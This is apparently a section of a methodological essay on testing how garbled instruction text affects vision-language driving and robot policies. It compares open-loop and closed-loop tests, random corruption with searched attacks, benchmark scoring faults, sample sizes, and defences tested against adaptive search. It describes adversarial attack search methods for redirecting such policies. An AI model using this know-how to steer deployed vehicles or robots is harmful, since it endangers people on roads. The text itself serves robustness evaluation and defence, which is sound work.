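The number of model calls in each kind of test is a simple product:

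- Open-loop search: scenes × queries
- Random corruption in closed loop: rollouts × steps
- Rollout-level search: candidates × rollouts × steps

Suppose an evaluator can afford 20,000 model calls, and assume again that a rollout has 200 steps, with one call at each.

| Test | What 20,000 calls buy | Simulator steps |
|---|---|---|
| One random corruption per recorded scene | 20,000 scenes | 0 |
| Open-loop search | 200 scenes × 100 queries | 0 |
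| Random corruption in closed loop | 100 rollouts × 200 steps | 20,000 |
| Rollout-level search | 10 candidates × 10 rollouts × 200 steps | 20,000 |

The 20,000 calls alone take 33 minutes at 99 milliseconds each, or 3.9 hours at 704 milliseconds. The closed-loop tests must also simulate the car's motion and render its camera views. With four cameras, 20,000 steps require 80,000 new images. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that testing one model in the CARLA simulator takes hours.

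The search in the attack study probably took no more model calls than the test without a search. One pass over the 195 scenes attacking Alpamayo 1's path took about 14,000 calls, because successful searches stop early. The test without a search would take 20,000 calls for fifty corrupted and fifty clean rollouts, under the same assumption of 200 steps per rollout.

Rollout-level search needs far more compute at a useful scale. In the table, it covers only ten clips, so one clip changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and there is no budget left for clean drives. Trying 100 candidates on each of 50 clips would take a million calls, or 28 hours at the faster speed and about eight days at the slower one, not counting rendering. Repeating each rollout three times to average out chance would triple these totals.

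A simulator, unlike a real car, can also pause while an evaluator tries 100 texts at a single step. Searching this way at every step of 50 rollouts would take the same million calls but only 10,000 simulator steps, because the car moves once per search. The resulting greedy attack would be unrealistic on a moving car but still useful as a stress test.

Speeding up a model can change the policy under test. FlashDrive cuts the time for a call to Alpamayo 1 from 704 to 155 milliseconds. The error of a single sampled path falls from 1.87 to 1.66 metres, but the error of the best of six paths rises from 0.80 to 0.91 metres. Attack results on the faster version may therefore not apply exactly to the original.

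### Faults in closed-loop benchmarks

Feedback makes a test more realistic only if the simulated world responds as the real one would. CARLA's streets are synthetic, and AlpaSim's reconstructed views usually get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. A car that strays after a perturbed input may therefore receive worse images than it would in the unperturbed run, and the rendering could cause some of its later errors.

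Traffic that follows recorded paths can cause false collisions, but it can also hide real danger. Garbled text might make the tested car cut in front of another vehicle. If the recorded gap is just large enough, the manoeuvre looks harmless, although a real driver might have swerved into someone else. Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, avoids this problem by using traffic that reacts to the tested car.

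However, Bench2Drive's scoring has had serious faults. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) found that its comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores, and both stood still for nearly half the time.

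Bench2Drive splits each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning stay within limits taken from human driving. The code assumed ten measurements per second when the simulator recorded twenty, which doubled the calculated jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, making the rates about 57 times too large. As a result, moving cars nearly always failed and a stationary car passed in every segment. Correcting the calculations reduced the correlation between the comfort score and standing still to 0.66. Scoring segments of equal distance instead of equal duration reduced it to 0.06.

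If garbled text made a car freeze, the original score would record a more comfortable ride. A similar problem may have affected *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which used the same kind of segment. It tested models that give driving commands in words, which a second language model converts into steering, throttle and brake. Making the second model choose from a fixed list of controls raised comfort scores in all eight pairings of models, which the paper attributes to steadier driving. But in seven of the eight, the car also drove more slowly relative to traffic, so the scores may have risen because it spent more time standing still.

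A second fault, in Bench2Drive's default controller, can hide the effect of an attack. The controller sometimes overrides the steering that a model plans and steers toward the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames. Of the eight models, only UniAD and VAD use this controller. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned the override off on ten development routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed. A baseline that used no sensor data, drove at a constant speed and steered toward the route points scored 48.57. With the override on, the controller would often correct UniAD's steering even if a corruption had ruined the planned steering.

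The benchmark also gave both models route points much farther ahead than those in their training data. For UniAD, the median distance was 64.6 metres in the test and 4.9 metres in training, so even its clean drives had unfamiliar inputs. In published results on the full set of 220 routes, UniAD scored 45.81 and VAD scored 42.35. With both navigation faults corrected, VAD scores 46.18 and UniAD scores 37.58. Some of that reversal could be chance, since scores for the same model vary by about five points between runs.

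Scoring rules can affect a policy's score as much as its driving does. Under one set of rules, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies a route's score by 0.7, so two penalties roughly halve it. Another set reports speed separately and allows more time. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first set and 73.86 under the second. A corruption that makes a car hesitant would look much more harmful under the first set, even if the car drove identically under both.

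### Tests on real vehicles

Hardware adds delays and mechanical limits that a simulator may leave out. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four general-purpose AI models steer a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones. The car could keep moving while a model computed its next command. With GPT-6 Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between the camera taking an image and the resulting command taking effect. The steering took 4.0 seconds to make most of a requested change when the car was stationary and 1.9 seconds when it was rolling. In one attempt, a model commanded a speed of 1 metre per second and the car reached 2.8.

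Such delays are especially relevant to attacks that lengthen a model's reasoning. In FlashDrive's timings, Alpamayo 1 spends 262 of its 704 milliseconds generating its explanation. Doubling the explanation's length would add about a quarter of a second, during which a car at 36 kilometres per hour travels 2.6 metres. The delay would have no effect in a simulator that pauses until the model responds.

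A road test of garbled text is technically possible. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that NVIDIA has driven the first Alpamayo model in city traffic without human intervention. But every drive needs a vehicle, a safe place and a person ready to brake, and someone has to return the car to the same starting position each time. DrivingBench consists of 11 attempts, one per model. The safety driver braked to end all ten failures, so nobody knows how far the car would have strayed or what it would have hit.

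Researchers often make hardware tests easier to keep them safe and affordable. *BENCH2ADVLM* covers 220 ordinary and 220 dangerous routes in simulation, but in its physical tests, small robot cars follow lanes on a miniature road layout. OmniDrive, the best model, completed 82% and 86% of its attempts on the two robots but succeeded on at most 13% of the ordinary simulated routes. The tasks are too different for the physical result to confirm or contradict the simulated one.

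Small samples also make rare failures hard to measure. Thirty drives without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Hardware tests of this size are less useful for estimating how often an attack causes a crash than for measuring delays and steering response, which engineers can build into a simulator.

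## Combining both tests in one evaluation

An evaluator can fill all four cells of the earlier table using the same scenes, texts and error measure. The hard part is matching the two columns, because an ordinary open-loop test takes one plan from one moment, while a policy in a simulator may plan ten times a second and read the garbled text each time.

### One design for four cells

One solution is to drive each scene once in the simulator with clean text and save the camera images and motion history at every step. Each garbled text then goes through two tests:

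- **Fixed observations:** The policy receives the saved images in order, together with the garbled text. The simulator moves the car along each plan until the next one arrives, but the images keep coming from the clean drive.
- **Responsive observations:** The car starts from the same place with the same text, but the images come from wherever the car has gone.

Both tests use the same number of plans, the same controller and the same vehicle model, and both produce a driven path. They differ only in whether the policy sees the result of its own driving. An attack might count as successful if, after five seconds, the car is more than a metre from where it was at that time in the clean drive. The distance is measured only once, at a fixed time, so each run has one chance to exceed the threshold.

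If the evaluator runs 20 garbled texts on every scene without stopping early, the same runs provide the results for both rows. The average share of texts that succeed is the success rate for a random corruption. The share of scenes where at least one text succeeds is the success rate for a search with a budget of 20.

The price is that the fixed-observation test needs as many model calls as the rollouts and saves only the rendering.

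### Four invented rates

Suppose the evaluator tests 100 scenes and gets these results.

| | Fixed observations | Responsive observations |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 garbled texts succeeds | 30% | 36% |
| A single garbled text succeeds | 4% | 12% |

Comparing results within each column shows that search adds 26 percentage points with fixed observations and 24 with responsive ones. Comparing within each row shows that feedback adds 8 points for a single text and 6 for the search. A reader who saw only the 30% for search with fixed observations and the 12% for a single text with responsive ones might think that feedback weakened the attack, although it raised the rate in both rows.

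The interaction is the amount by which feedback changes the effect of search: (36 − 12) − (30 − 4) = −2 points. Although this is close to zero, feedback triples the rate for a single text and raises the searched rate by only a fifth. On scenes where at least one text works, the share of texts that succeed rises from 4/30, or 13%, to 12/36, or 33%. Feedback therefore seems to make more texts harmful on vulnerable scenes without making many more scenes vulnerable. The evaluator should check this scene by scene, because the 36 scenes may not include all of the original 30.

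Now suppose the evaluator also reruns the clean text 20 times on each scene and scores those runs in the same way.

| | Fixed observations | Responsive observations |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 20 clean reruns "succeeds" | 8% | 25% |
| A single clean rerun "succeeds" | 1% | 7% |

After subtracting these rates, a single garbled text adds 3 points without feedback and 5 with it, while the search adds 22 and 11. Of the 8 points that feedback seemed to add for a single text, 6 also appear with clean text. The interaction is now (11 − 5) − (22 − 3) = −13 points, so the search's advantage over a single garbled text is much smaller when the policy can respond to where the car is.

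Part of that fall could occur because a scene that already fails on clean text can't become a new failure. But this doesn't explain all of it, because the rate also falls among scenes that pass on clean text, from 24% (22 of 92) to 15% (11 of 75). Most likely, the policy steers back from many of the bad plans a search can find. Its unsteady driving on clean text (7%) is at least as big a problem as random garbling (5 points).

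With 100 scenes, these differences would still be uncertain. Twenty runs on one street are not independent, so the evaluator should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes. *RECAST* (2026), a paper on driving simulation, does this with 54 rollouts from nine scenes, keeping each scene's six rollouts together.

Fu and colleagues report a real interaction, though in the training of driving models. They measured how much strong blur and darkness lowered a model's driving score. Compared with leaving the model's vision-language component frozen, adapting it on clean images alone made the drop 0.33 points larger, while adapting it on a mix that included blurred and darkened images made the drop 0.66 points smaller. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −0.66 − 0.33 = −0.99 points (95% interval −1.24 to −0.75). Testing only one kind of training data would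 have given the wrong idea of what adaptation does.

Some robotics studies already compare two cells in the responsive column. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a patch of random noise in the camera image raised the failure rate of the robot policy OpenVLA by about 22 percentage points, and an optimised patch raised it by a further 53 points. In *BadWAM* (2026), optimised image changes consistently did more damage than random ones of the same maximum size.

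### Controls for chance

The clean reruns in the example are the most important control, and there should be as many of them as garbled tries. A few clean rollouts per scene are enough to estimate an average across many scenes, but not to show that any one scene is safe. If three clean drives of a clip all succeed, the true failure rate on that clip could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. After ten successful drives, it could still be as high as 26%.

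The evaluator should also repeat part of the test with a different saved clean drive. If the first one was unusual, every later run will look displaced.

Shared random seeds, as in Goyal's robot tests, reduce the noise further as long as the two runs still receive similar images. A fixed traffic seed doesn't make CARLA repeatable, so *Beyond Infraction Scores* treats every run as a separate random draw.

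The design above uses the same text throughout a run. A second set of runs should redraw the typing errors at every step, to measure how much the effects of the errors cancel out across steps.

### How many clips a collision count needs

In a paired comparison, the evaluator runs each clip twice, once with clean text and once with garbled text. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) scores such pairs as a gain, a loss or a tie. If the car crashes in both runs or in neither, the clip is a tie and adds nothing to the difference between the two conditions. This keeps easy and hard clips from distorting the result.

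Suppose garbled text raises the collision rate from 5% to 10%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. With separate clips for the two conditions, the number needed for each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.05 · 0.95 + 0.10 · 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

With pairs, the number depends on *d*, the share of clips where the two outcomes differ:

*n* = (1.96·√*d* + 0.84·√(*d* − 0.05²))² / 0.05²

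| Clips that gain a collision | Clips that lose one | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 155 |
| 7% | 2% | about 280 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | about 435 |

The last row covers the case where the two outcomes on a clip are unrelated, so pairing barely helps. Even then, the paired test needs only 435 clips, each used twice, while the unpaired test needs 860 different clips.

Fifty clips are far too few in every case. The evaluator would expect two or three collisions with clean text and five with garbled text. Even if every clip that had a collision with clean text also had one with garbled text, at least six more clips would need a collision with garbled text for a significant result, and the chance of that is about 4%. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found three or four extra collisions for Alpamayo 1, but that result can't show whether garbled text makes crashes more common. Finding no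 extra collisions wouldn't have shown that garbled text is safe, either.

Testing for a common outcome takes fewer clips. If garbling raised the share of clips with a large path deviation by 20 points, and the outcomes differed in 30% of pairs, 57 pairs would be enough to detect the increase.

When comparing planners, the number of collisions matters more than the number of observations. *MOVER* checked 15,357 combinations of observation and time horizon for each of four related planners, but found only 18 to 31 collisions per planner, too few to tell the planners apart.

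An evaluator who repeatedly checks the results and stops as soon as they seem significant will raise too many false alarms. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares tests that allow early stopping while controlling the false-alarm rate. Testing several cells, models and thresholds also increases the chance of a false alarm. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of driving models in unfamiliar conditions, uses paired tests with Holm's correction. For eight comparisons, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on.

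*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, found that only 70 of 113 papers state how many real trials support their main result.

### Matched scenes in Fail2Drive

For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single unfamiliar change, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian would normally cross. They ran each model with three random seeds. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the ordinary ones.

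Changing the routes reduced SimLingo's success rate more than HiP-AD's. SimLingo fell from 79.3% on the ordinary routes to 55.0% on the matching changed routes, a drop of 24 percentage points, while HiP-AD fell from 70.7% to 56.7%, a drop of 14. The two would look equally robust if they were tested only on the changed routes.

Both routes in a pair are closed-loop tests, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the scene but not the effect of feedback. Matched pairs are easier to build for garbled text, because the street can stay the same in both routes.

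The scenes should also include some where the car should stop and some where it should continue. Otherwise, a corruption that makes the car freeze could look harmless or even helpful. A combined driving score can also be higher for a model that wrongly fails to stop. When two parked cars blocked a road in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, a model that made contact while pushing past them averaged 52.2 points, while the models that correctly stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. That study therefore also measures how often a model passes cleanly where it can and stops where it can't, so a model that always stops gets only half marks.

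### Using a search to choose rollouts

Running every text on every scene takes a lot of compute, so an evaluator may prefer to search on recorded scenes first and replay only the worst cases in the simulator. This works well for finding failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

Suppose a search covers 2,000 scenes and flags the 200 where it finds a damaging text. The evaluator has time for 100 rollouts, so they run 50 flagged scenes and 50 others, each with the worst text the search found for it. The car fails in 20 of the flagged scenes and 2 of the others.

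| Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Flagged scenes only | 40% |
| All 100 rollouts pooled | 22% |
| Weighted by the share of each group: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% | 7.6% |

Only the last figure estimates the rate over all 2,000 scenes. Almost half of it comes from scenes the search did not flag, because there are nine times as many of them as flagged scenes. An evaluator who replayed only flagged scenes would miss those failures. The estimate is also rough, because 2 failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 13%. To estimate the rate, more of the rollouts should go to the unflagged scenes.

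Selection also picks some inputs that succeeded by chance, so the evaluator should replay them with new random seeds and report only the replayed result. The evaluator should also replay the clean text on the same scenes, because a search tends to flag scenes where the policy is already unsteady.

The search can miss adversarial inputs as well as scenes. In the robot study by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, inputs found by searching on fixed observations redirected the robot far less often than inputs found by a search that learned from rollouts.

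### Testing a defence

Evaluating a defence requires running the same comparisons with and without it. It also requires a test on clean inputs, because a robot that refuses every command can't be redirected but also can't do its normal tasks.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested a normaliser that repairs the text before it reaches the driving model. It cut the open-loop attack success rate against Alpamayo 1's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8% and adds almost no delay.

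This result supports only the claim that the normaliser blocks much of one kind of random noise on recorded scenes. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say it doesn't address adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and looks for text that gets through. An open-loop result also doesn't show that the car drives better with the defence.

Some of the remaining 42.8% could be due to chance. An evaluator can check by counting the successes where the normaliser turned the garbled and clean prompts into identical text, since garbling can't have caused those. The default prompt is an unusually easy case, because software that knows what the prompt should be could restore it. Navigation commands vary, so they are a harder test.

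Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five defences for π0.5 on one group of simulated tasks. They reran their rollout-level search with each defence in place, so the attacker could adapt to it.

| Treatment of the instruction | Clean success retained | Redirected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 95.1% |
| Standardise unusual characters | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Tidy spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
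| Correct spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Map to the nearest command on a fixed list | 94.2% | 7.4% |

The fixed list works best because the policy never sees the attacker's text. The attack can then succeed only if the software picks the wrong command. Engineers can test that step on millions of altered instructions without running a robot.

Using a list of commands makes the software less flexible. If the list has no command for putting a mug next to a plate, the software may select the one for putting it on the plate. Spelling correction has a milder version of this problem, since it can turn "pan" into "pen" if "pan" is missing from its vocabulary.

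The redirection rates could make a defence look slightly too good. If a defence stops the robot from completing the original task, or stops the attacker's direct instruction from working, the study counts the attack as a failure. The rates also don't count runs in which the robot merely fails its task, so a defence could turn redirections into such failures and still score well. The 7.4% rate is also specific to the search used, and a better search might find more, as happened with the simulated walking robots.

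These results are stronger evidence of protection against a deliberate attacker than the normaliser's results, because they include both feedback and an adaptive search. They don't show that the same defences would protect a car, where commands can contain street names and numbers, as in "turn left in 200 metres", that no short list can cover.

The patch study shows why an evaluation should test a defence against both random and optimised inputs. Retraining OpenVLA's image encoder lowered the failure rate from about 47% to 27% under random patches, and from nearly 100% to about 65% under optimised patches. A test with only random patches would have made the retrained robot look far safer than it was.

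### Which cell supports which claim

| Claim | Cell that can support it | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Some harmless-looking text can spoil this policy's plan | Searched, fixed observations | As many clean queries as garbled ones, and reruns of the winning text |
| A typical corruption changes the plan by a given amount | Random, fixed observations | Repeated clean queries |
| Everyday noise makes the car drive worse | Random, responsive observations | Several clean rollouts, realistic errors, and both persistent and fresh corruption |
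| Everyday noise raises collisions from 5% to 10% | Random, responsive observations | About 155 to 435 pairs of rollouts |
| An attacker can cause a chosen outcome | Searched, responsive observations | Reruns with new seeds and slightly different starting positions |
| Search does more damage than random noise | Both cells in one column | The same scenes, noise and success condition |
| Feedback amplifies the error | Both cells in one row | The same texts and number of plans, with clean runs in both cells |
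| A defence helps against everyday noise | Random, responsive observations, with and without the defence | Clean driving with the defence switched on |
| A defence withstands a given attacker | Searched, responsive observations | A new search through the defence |
| No harmless-looking change can cause a crash | None of the four | A mathematical proof that covers every permitted change |
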